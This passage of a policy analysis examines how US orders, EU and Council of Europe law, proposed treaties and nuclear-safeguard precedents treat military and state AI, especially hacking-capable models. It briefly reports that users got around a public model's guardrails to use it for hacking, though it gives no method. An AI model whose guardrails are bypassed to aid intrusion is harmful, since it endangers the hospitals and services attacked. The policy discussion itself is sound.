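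Other parts of the order favour fixing software flaws. Officials were to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and coordinate the patches. The order does not specify whether the NSA must hand over flaws it finds for its own operations. Officials were also to help critical services get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, but makes no comparable promise to foreign institutions.

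Three days later Trump signed a second document, about the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Secretary, and to the heads of the CIA, the FBI and national intelligence, among others. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists its main aims:

- agencies should rapidly adopt the most advanced models, from several vendors;
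- the systems they field should be robust, steerable and controllable;
- accountability should follow the constitutional chain of command.

The memorandum also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). It directed agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Hegseth was to update the policy on autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects on which Anthropic had refused to give way.

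Another provision of the memo requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system without the federal government's knowledge and approval, as quoted by Fudan University in Shanghai. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls this provision the most striking, and the Council on Foreign Relations connects it to the quarrel with Anthropic.

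The clause would also be hard to reconcile with some designs for an international key. Under the proposal for cryptographic licences on AI chips, foreign signatories could stop a computation by letting its licence expire. The memorandum does not mention international bodies, and a treaty could make an exception for them. But a government that won't let its own supplier hold an off switch seems unlikely to give one to a group of foreign states without a hard negotiation.

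EPIC, a civil liberties group, raised a different objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law while instructing agencies to deploy AI faster.

### Eighteen days of export controls

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after giving the government a preview and working with it to reduce the risks. HSF Kramer describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use, and Mythos 5 was its restricted counterpart. Within days of the release, reports appeared that users could get around Fable's guardrails and use it for hacking.

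On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. It ordered Anthropic to prevent any foreign national from using them and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by citizenship, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

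HSF Kramer describes this as the first government order to use export controls to block foreigners' access to a frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly concerned chips and computing hardware. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access to the models overnight. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the harm to its business. Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than sue, so it did not ask a court to decide whether the Commerce Department had the power it claimed.

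In the events of 2026 that come closest to the subject of a two-key system, the United States treated a capability as too dangerous for people abroad while seeking the same capability for itself. Those positions may be consistent, since a state may reasonably trust its own vetted staff with a tool that it would not offer to every customer, and the order responded to a specific report of weak guardrails. But the order restricted access by nationality. It barred a hospital's security team in Canada as well as criminals abroad, and if Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5.

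The episode also shows that a single government can act within hours of deciding that a public model is unsafe, and can reverse itself in less than three weeks. An international body that had to consult its members would probably be slower to do either. The delay would matter more for a product already in use than for a training run, which takes months to prepare. If a two-key system covered released models, the home state would probably need authority to suspend a model before consulting the international body.

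### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody has seen

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day the government partly reopened access to Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

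| Model | Dates in 2026 | Who could use it | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | from 7 April | a few dozen companies and the US government | Anthropic's own choice; the White House reportedly opposed a larger group |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 26 June | switched off worldwide | binding export controls on foreign nationals |
| Mythos 5 | 26 to 30 June | a limited set of vetted users | export controls, with government authorisation |
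| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to about 8 July | a small group of partners known to the government | a government request |

The request to OpenAI had no stated legal force, but it came two weeks after Commerce had demonstrated its power over a competitor. HSF Kramer advises businesses that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary review. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. If that is right, the United States acquired something close to national control over releases in about five weeks, although its order had disclaimed such control.

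Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators asked the administration in writing for details. Without the text, outsiders cannot know how a developer would contest a decision, or whether the government applies the same standard to its own projects as to public releases.

Allied governments also had reason to care about this. Britain's AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, reportedly did no pre-release testing of a successor, Mythos 5.1, in September. This doesn't by itself show that Washington blocked the testing, and AISI did test OpenAI's Astra models. But it suggests that such access is fragile when it depends on goodwill. Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. An international body with members that Washington trusts less could hardly count on better treatment, so it would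 need a legal right to examine models.

### The September accord

Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, but its practical deadlines came later. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

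The companies are to choose their auditors before the standards exist. An auditor may still find problems that a company has missed or played down, and regular audits would leave a record that a later regulator could use. But these auditors will examine the companies, and the accord's published commitments do not require an audit of how the NSA uses a model or guards its copy.

### The argument over American control

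The government's case is that hostile states and criminals will soon have tools like Mythos whatever the United States does, so its own agencies should learn to use them first and its networks should be ready. The short lag between frontier models and open ones supports this. It also holds that foreign access spreads the danger. Someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't obtain its weights, but gains much of its hacking skill if the guardrails fail. On this view, a review of up to 30 days is a modest burden. A White House spokeswoman quoted by IAPP called the June order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

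Supporters also make a democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal, contends that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a company embedded in military systems should not hold a "private veto over lawful operations". This argument is persuasive against a company, but it does less to justify unreviewed control over a technology whose failures would injure people in other countries, who do not vote in American elections.

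Critics mostly accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration on most issues, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects to the lack of law and transparency. It argues that while the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's product to help a competitor. It does not allege that either has happened. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

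Secrecy also leaves governments abroad dependent on what Washington and the developers choose to tell them.

The events of 2026 are limited evidence about a two-key system, because every control in the table applied to a finished model and nobody asked for permission to begin a training run. They do show that a government can want a capability for its own agencies while fearing it in foreign hands, which until 2026 was mostly conjecture about frontier AI. They also show that a government will put heavy pressure on a supplier that tries to limit how the capability is used.

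No international reviewer took part at any stage, and nobody outside the United States had the authority to examine or refuse the NSA's reported work with Mythos. It is therefore unknown whether such a reviewer would have judged that work catastrophic, whether tighter security for the model's weights would have satisfied it, and whether the US government would have obeyed a refusal.

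## How do AI laws and proposed international agencies treat military and secret work?

Few laws apply to developers of frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. In the sample, 22% of provisions were in binding law, and prohibitions covered uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Most of these prohibitions therefore resemble a purpose test. An international key would instead need rules based on a model's capabilities, applied before anyone uses it.

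### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) traces the clause to the last stage of the negotiations. The clause followed a long dispute in which member states tried to keep control of security matters and the EU's Court of Justice repeatedly attached conditions to that control.

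The word "exclusively" is the main limit on this carve-out. Without it, a company could take a whole product out of the Act by finding one military customer. Recital 24, a paragraph of the Act's preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, deals with mixed cases:

- If a company sells a system for both security and civilian purposes, the system is inside the Act and the company must comply.
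- If an intelligence agency takes a civilian system and uses it for national security, that use is outside the Act, even if the agency modifies the system.
- If the police or a relief organisation borrows a military system, even temporarily, that use is inside the Act, and the borrower must make sure that the system complies.

### One model with two customers

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to the public in Europe and also supplies it to a member state's signals agency. The company still has all its usual duties for the public product, including the assessment of cyber and biological risks described earlier. The agency has no duties under the Act when it uses its copy to break into foreign networks. The duties may differ even if the two copies have identical weights, because they depend on how the model is sold and used.

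Under this arrangement, an outside reviewer would still learn something about the agency's model, because the company has to assess the model it sells to the public and the agency's copy starts with the same abilities. But once the agency fine-tunes its copy, the company's assessment describes a model that the agency no longer uses.

The company could also build a separate version for the agency from the start, as Anthropic did for the US government with Claude Gov. A European equivalent would serve only national security, so it would be outside the Act from its first day. A lawyer might argue that a company selling weights to an agency must still assess catastrophic risks, because Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems" while the duties to assess those risks apply to general-purpose "models" that a developer places on the EU market. The argument would meet strong resistance, since the same article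 preserves member states' powers over national security, and it would fail against an agency that trained its own model and didn't sell it. Even where those duties apply, the Act doesn't require anyone to approve a training run before it starts.

Vogiatzoglou concludes that a developer with both kinds of customer will have to build at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. Recital 24 seems a little more flexible, because a single compliant system can serve both. The developer needs a second version only if the agency wants something the Act would not allow in a public product. An agency is likely to want that from a hacking model, so the exemption is most attractive for the versions that an international reviewer would most want to see.

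Vogiatzoglou also doubts that separate security products will be profitable, and suggests that the exception may be more of a "power play" than something companies use. That doubt was reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon has since weakened it, at least for governments with budgets of that size.

### Who decides what counts as national security?

The EU's Court of Justice can overrule a government that stretches the AI Act's national security carve-out, so governments do not have the final say on its scope. The court has long held that governments must read security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on data that telecoms companies hold about their customers, it limited the national security exception to activities that governments carry out without private companies. The AI Act's carve-out also covers private contractors, so Vogiatzoglou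 argues that it may conflict with the ruling and that a later judgment could narrow it.

The court also tried to separate national security from public security, which remains under EU law. A threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns a general and permanent risk of disturbance. A developer can hardly apply that test when releasing a product, because one model can serve both purposes. The signals agency's operators might use theirs against a known attacker one week and for routine searches of government software the next.

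Until someone brings a case, the European Commission and national authorities will decide how far the exception goes, and national practice may vary widely. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that governments used on phones, as a bad precedent for broad claims of national security. But the EU has a court with authority over its members. A worldwide AI body would start without one, so an exception copied from Article 2(3) would come much closer to letting each state decide for itself what is exempt.

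### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) has a wider exemption than the AI Act and treats national security differently from national defence.

Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption is granted on the condition that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention altogether, without giving states the option to apply it or setting a similar condition.

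It may be hard to tell which paragraph covers a signals agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, while GCHQ answers to Britain's Foreign Secretary. If the classification depended on an agency's parent department, the same flaw-finding model could count as defence in one country and as national security in the other. Article 3(2) also requires only a relation to national security, whereas the AI Act requires an exclusive purpose, so a system with some civilian uses might still qualify under Article 3(2).

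A third exclusion, in Article 3(3), would matter even for civilian models. It leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run comes before a model is available, so the convention would not normally cover it. Babická and Giacomin note in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the original draft expressly covered design and development.

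The convention was still not in force in late October 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so all three of those were still missing.

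### Are these exemptions too broad?

Civil-society groups objected while governments were still negotiating the convention. ECNL (2023), a European group that works on non-profit law, opposed a blanket exemption and pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's central treaty, covers national security. Babická and Giacomin explain that under that older treaty, a government may limit certain rights, such as privacy, for national security, but only if the law provides for it and a democratic society needs it. The European Court of Human Rights then usually checks whether the limit was proportionate, and the government has to defend its reasons. Under an exemption, it never has to do so.

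SecurityWeek objects that when tensions are high, a state can describe almost anything as a matter of national security. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds from the negotiating documents that protections weakened during the talks.

The European Commission (2025) says the defence exclusion follows the Council of Europe's own statute, which leaves defence outside the organisation's work. Babická and Giacomin argue that human rights law still applies to defence. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, and that clause would be unnecessary if the convention did not cover war.

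The main political defence of the exemptions is that states would not have signed without them. SecurityWeek presents them as necessary to get governments to agree. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel pressed for a convention that left out private companies, and they report that the European Commission lobbied to exclude systems built only for security and defence. All four states and the EU later signed. Nobody can know whether they would have refused a stricter text, but states that bargained hard over private companies would probably also have objected to limits on their intelligence services.

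Two years after the convention opened for signature, however, no state had ratified it. If the exemptions were meant to bring in states such as the United States, they had not yet produced a binding commitment from any of them. Ratification is often slow, though, and the delay may have nothing to do with security.

These critics mostly worry about people whom a government watches or polices. A leaked hacking model would also harm people in other countries, and the condition in Article 3(2) would probably help them less, because human rights treaties mainly cover how a state treats people under its own jurisdiction. The case against exempting catastrophic capabilities is therefore partly separate from the human rights case, and none of these texts deals with it directly.

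### Civil aviation as a model for civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the full report behind the GovAI proposal mentioned earlier, deliberately excludes military AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than individual companies or models. A state would be certified if its domestic rules met international standards and it enforced them. Other states would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

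The scheme borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The organization cannot ground an aircraft, but its standards have force because governments can restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight.

The treaty behind that organisation, the Chicago Convention of 1944, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", which include any aircraft used in military, customs or police services. The exclusion depends on an aircraft's use rather than its design, so it applies to the US Navy's P-8 submarine hunter but not to the Boeing 737 airliner on which the P-8 is based. A similar AI treaty could cover one copy of a model's weights and exclude an identical copy used by the military.

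The exclusion has worked tolerably well in aviation, but the treaty still places some limits on state aircraft. They may not fly over or land in another country without its permission, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft. A country therefore controls whether foreign state aircraft come near its people. It would have no such control over a stolen hacking model, which could spread through any internet connection. An accident with such a model could also be larger in scale than a military plane crash, because the model could copy itself.

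A treaty on civilian AI could borrow the idea of due regard, for instance by requiring states to protect the weights of excluded models to an agreed standard. This would not give the international body a key, but it would at least address theft, the risk that most concerns outsiders in the agency's case.

Starting with civilian AI still makes sense, because companies train most of the leading models, so a civilian regime would cover much of the field, and governments would find it easier to join. But under the certification scheme, no international official would review individual training runs. A state with sound civilian rules would keep its certificate whatever models its signals agency trained.

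### An agency that relies on access to chips

Belfield relies more on chip controls. Besides the national approvals described earlier, he explores three international institutions: an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national regimes, a Secure Chips Agreement, and a joint frontier project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. Under the chips agreement, a state could not import advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified its national regime.

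His national rules apply to companies, because he expects frontier training to become so expensive that only the largest firms, or governments, can pay for it. A company training a model for a signals agency would presumably need its own regulator's approval, like any other developer. The international agency would monitor that regulator's regime. If it thought the regulator had approved a dangerous military project too easily, its natural response would be to withdraw the country's certificate. The dispute would then be over the whole country's supply of chips instead of a single training run, so the agency might be reluctant to act.

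The threat of decertification would also be weakest against the states most likely to cause the problem. Countries that import all their advanced chips have much to lose. But the United States and its allies control much of the supply chain, so it would be hard to cut off the US chip supply through an agreement that the United States largely enforces itself.

Belfield's monitoring could still expose undeclared military projects. One technique he cites sends a cryptographic challenge to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is doing. But this helps only if auditors may check military data centres.

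The joint project would make governments developers themselves. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single state or a large company. Allies inside the project could object to a hacking model before anyone trained it, but states outside would not have that chance. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's final phase.

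### A draft treaty with no military exemption

Unlike the civilian schemes, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does not exempt armed forces or intelligence agencies from any of its fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues make no exemption because they regard artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, as a threat to everyone wherever it is built. Each state must obey the limits itself and enforce them on everyone within its jurisdiction.

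The limits depend on the amount of computation in a training run:

| Computation (operations) | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| up to 10<sup>22</sup> (about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips) | no report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | report in advance, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| above 10<sup>24</sup> | banned |
| above 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of models that predate the treaty | banned |

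GPT-4 would have been about 20 times over the main limit. The treaty's technical body may authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but the draft does not list military work among them. The body's director could add other activities judged safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

Projects in the middle band need approval from both a US and a Chinese inspector, which makes this a two-key system. For an American project, the US inspector would hold roughly the national key and the Chinese inspector the other. The inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, but the draft doesn't limit refusals to that ground, so a rival could block a project for its own reasons. A British project would need approval from two foreign governments.

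Even for secret work, a state under this review would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. According to the draft's commentary, some of the data may be classified, so access would be logged and copying banned to protect it. Separately, Article VII(5) makes the routine monitoring of chips less intrusive at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues accept that other states may consider this lighter treatment unfair, but they insist that inspectors still be able to confirm that a military data centre is not doing prohibited work.

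The draft is weaker on surprise inspections. Article X lets any member request an inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees by consensus, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers, including public officials and contractors, and offering them asylum. That would be a large concession for governments that prosecute people for leaking classified information.

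The members' intelligence services would do much of the remaining checking. The draft's permitted monitoring methods include satellites, signals intelligence and cyber capabilities, and Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage a dangerous project by hacking it. The signals agency that wants a flaw-finding model could therefore argue that it needs the model to enforce the treaty, and a body that refused would weaken one of its own sources of information.

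The draft might not stop the agency's present plans, because it was designed to prevent superintelligence, not hacking tools. States could continue to run existing models under monitoring. An agency that already held the weights of a model like Mythos could fine-tune them with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations without telling anyone. The agency would come into conflict with the draft when it wanted to train a much stronger successor.

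A state could also withdraw under Article XV if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state judges for itself whether this condition is met, though the other rules don't give it that discretion. It must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it would remain exposed to sabotage or attack if others believed it was developing superintelligence. The right to leave also affects how hard a state can bargain over a refusal, which a later section considers.

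Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for such a treaty and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They argue that the risk of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. In the earlier model's terms, they assume that s is close to 1. A government that accepted this premise would have little reason to want a military exemption for superintelligence, though it might still want one for a hacking model.

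### Could deterrence replace an agency?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company, argues that armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. This demand is what makes military exemptions so popular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect rivals to stop when a test finds such a capability, and they think a treaty without reliable verification would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

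"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence to restrain states, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Military secrecy would not exempt a project, since a rival would have as much reason to attack a classified project as a commercial one.

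This doesn't require states to accept a foreign official's decision, but it is poorly suited to the signals agency's model. Rivals might risk a confrontation to stop a bid for permanent dominance, but probably not to stop one more hacking tool, especially when they are building their own. Sabotage also requires skill at breaking into well-defended computers, which gives states that rely on it another reason to want such tools. And because a rival acts to protect itself, it has no particular reason to intervene on behalf of a hospital in a third country.

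The draft by Scher and colleagues also turns to sabotage or force if everything else fails, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. They believe inspections and agreed limits could make such action rare. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that great powers would let an institution restrain them, although they too would welcome more transparency between rivals. Whether inspectors could verify a secret project without learning its secrets is therefore central to the dispute.

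### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks might eventually lead to reviews of individual models, but a power to refuse a training run would be a large further step.

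In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The order and the memorandum of June 2026 were consistent with that position. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's view that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity.

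China has been more welcoming to international institutions, particularly those that would share technology and coordinate standards. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, could threaten human survival. A government that accepts this warning could still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre.

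The United States and China have agreed on one military limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either country to accept inspections or give up a capability it wanted, both of which a refusal of the signals agency's model would require.

Schwab and colleagues also summarise an assessment by Chatham House, a British policy institute, that rivalry rules out binding commitments for now. Chatham House expects serious coordination to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If so, the first international body for AI is likely to keep the exemptions of the institution it is built on.

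### Which designs would face the clash?

| Design | Status in late 2026 | State and military development | Could an outsider refuse the agency's training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | outside if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | no |
| Council of Europe convention | signed but not in force | defence outside; national security optional | no |
| Certification of civilian AI | proposed | outside | no |
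| International AI agency with chip controls | proposed | company rules could cover contractors; agencies' own projects are less certain | not directly, but it could threaten the country's chip supply |
| Superintelligence treaty | proposed | inside | yes, for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations |
| Deterrence by sabotage | proposed strategy | a possible target | no, but a rival might attack it |

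Only the superintelligence treaty lets a foreign official block a state's military project before it begins. It is also the furthest from anything governments have agreed to. The existing laws and the certification scheme avoid a clash between state and reviewer by exempting such projects, which makes them easier to join but does not reduce the danger to other countries. They may even increase that danger slightly if developers respond by moving their riskiest work into separate products for exempt customers.

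The older human rights convention suggests a compromise that none of the AI designs fully adopts. It covers national security work but lets a government argue that security justifies what it has done. An AI body could similarly review every large training run, including military ones, and accept security needs as a justification that the state must support with evidence. However, much of that evidence would be classified, and the people judging it might include officials from countries the state intends to spy on.

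## How do nuclear inspections deal with military uses of nuclear material?

In the early 1970s, governments had to decide how a state could use nuclear material for a secret military purpose while foreign inspectors checked that it was not building a bomb. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which had tested a bomb before 1967, to keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their peaceful nuclear activities. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from the states that have it.

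This bargain allows some military uses of nuclear material that the IAEA doesn't ordinarily inspect. For example, a non-nuclear-weapon state may build a reactor to power a submarine, since the reactor isn't a weapon. The ordinary inspections don't cover that reactor because they apply only to peaceful uses.

### Different rules for the nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty under the treaty to accept inspections, and all of them run nuclear submarines without accounting to the IAEA for the fuel. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this inequality in 1967, while the treaty was still being negotiated, because they feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The United States responded by volunteering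 its own civilian facilities for inspection, under an agreement it signed in 1977 that took effect in 1980. The offer excluded facilities with direct national security significance.

The United States kept a similar exclusion when inspections became more intrusive. In the 1990s, after inspectors had failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. The US version, in force since 2009, does not apply where it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related locations and information. The United States decides for itself when this exclusion applies. It may also use managed access near such activities, shielding secrets during a visit while still helping inspectors check compliance. The standard protocol for non-nuclear-weapon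 states allows managed access but has no national security exclusion.

The exclusion does little harm to the treaty's main purpose, because inspectors look for states that are secretly building a bomb, and the United States has bombs openly and lawfully. A similar exclusion for frontier AI would do more harm, because the country claiming it would also be home to many of the models that other states fear.

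### What paragraph 14 requires

The IAEA negotiates its agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states from a model text known as INFCIRC/153, which it published in IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 14 applies when a state wants to take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty allows. In the text reproduced by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, the procedure runs as follows:

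1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that it has not already promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, for example to the country that supplied it.
2. The state promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while it is outside inspection.
3. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspection will stop. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its uninspected material, and of any exports.
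4. Inspection resumes as soon as the state returns the material to a peaceful nuclear activity.

Paragraph 14(c) limits the IAEA's role. The IAEA must give its agreement as promptly as possible, and the agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", nor may it concern how the state uses the material in that activity. The IAEA could therefore object that a state had offered to report too little, but not that it shouldn't have submarines. This is much weaker than an international key, because the state alone decides on the military project.

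Under paragraph 14, whether a use is lawful depends on its purpose, so a state may use uranium in a ship's reactor but not in a bomb. While the material is in the ship, the IAEA relies mainly on the state's promise. Its independent evidence comes from comparing the material that left inspection with the material that came back. If the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that inspected material has stayed out of weapons, the Board may report the matter to the UN Security Council.

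The drafters did not define the permitted military activities or say when material becomes part of one. Suppose a state enriches uranium, makes it into fuel and loads it into a submarine. On a narrow reading, the exemption starts when the fuel is loaded, and inspectors can track the uranium until then. On a broad reading, enriching uranium for the navy is already a military activity, so inspectors could not monitor the plants where a state could most easily make material for a bomb.

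### Canada, Australia, Brazil and South Korea

By spring 2025, paragraph 14 had been available for more than fifty years. No state had ever concluded an arrangement under it, according to a concept note for a workshop that China organised in Vienna that April, included in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025).

Canada could have been the first to use it. In 1987 its government announced that it would buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines, but it dropped the plan in 1989 to save money. While the plan was in place, Tariq Rauf, who later coordinated verification policy at the IAEA, co-wrote a study on nuclear submarines and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) examines three countries that are now seeking nuclear-powered submarines.

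Australia announced in September 2021 that it would acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. The two countries will supply complete, welded reactor units with enough fuel to last each submarine's lifetime. The fuel is weapons-grade, containing about 93% to 97% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or open the reactors, though Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those commitments.

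The three partners have also given the IAEA some leverage that paragraph 14 does not. Under their own agreement, in force since January 2025, Britain and the United States can transfer nuclear material only once Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The IAEA can therefore block the fuel by withholding its agreement, but paragraph 14(c) restricts its grounds for doing so. The talks were continuing in June 2026, and the Mission reported that they covered the design of the zone within which the IAEA will account for nuclear material.

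Brazil is developing its submarine reactor and making the fuel itself, with past German help on enrichment and French help on the submarine's construction. The fuel is low-enriched, at under 20% uranium-235, and would need further enrichment to make a practical bomb. Brazil's inspection agreement also includes Argentina and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, ABACC. Article 13 of that agreement provides for "special procedures" where the model text refers to the non-application of safeguards, but Rauf considers the two provisions essentially the same in scope. He regards Brazil as the harder country to inspect because a state with its own enrichment plants has more ways to divert material, and because Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol.

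South Korea joined them after a summit between Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Trump in October 2025. In May 2026 it presented a plan to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that South Korea has US consent to use fuel enriched to just below 20%. It has not settled where the fuel will come from. The Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* points out that if South Korea made the fuel itself, it could use the same technology to produce weapons-grade uranium.

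| Country | Fuel | Source of fuel | Position with the IAEA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (1987–1989) | never loaded | none | abandoned before any arrangement |
| Australia | weapons-grade, sealed for life | Britain and the United States | talks on an arrangement still under way in June |
| Brazil | below 20%, replaced every 7 to 10 years or sooner | its own plants | talks on "special procedures", with ABACC |
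| South Korea | below 20% | undecided | formal notice in September, first talks in October |

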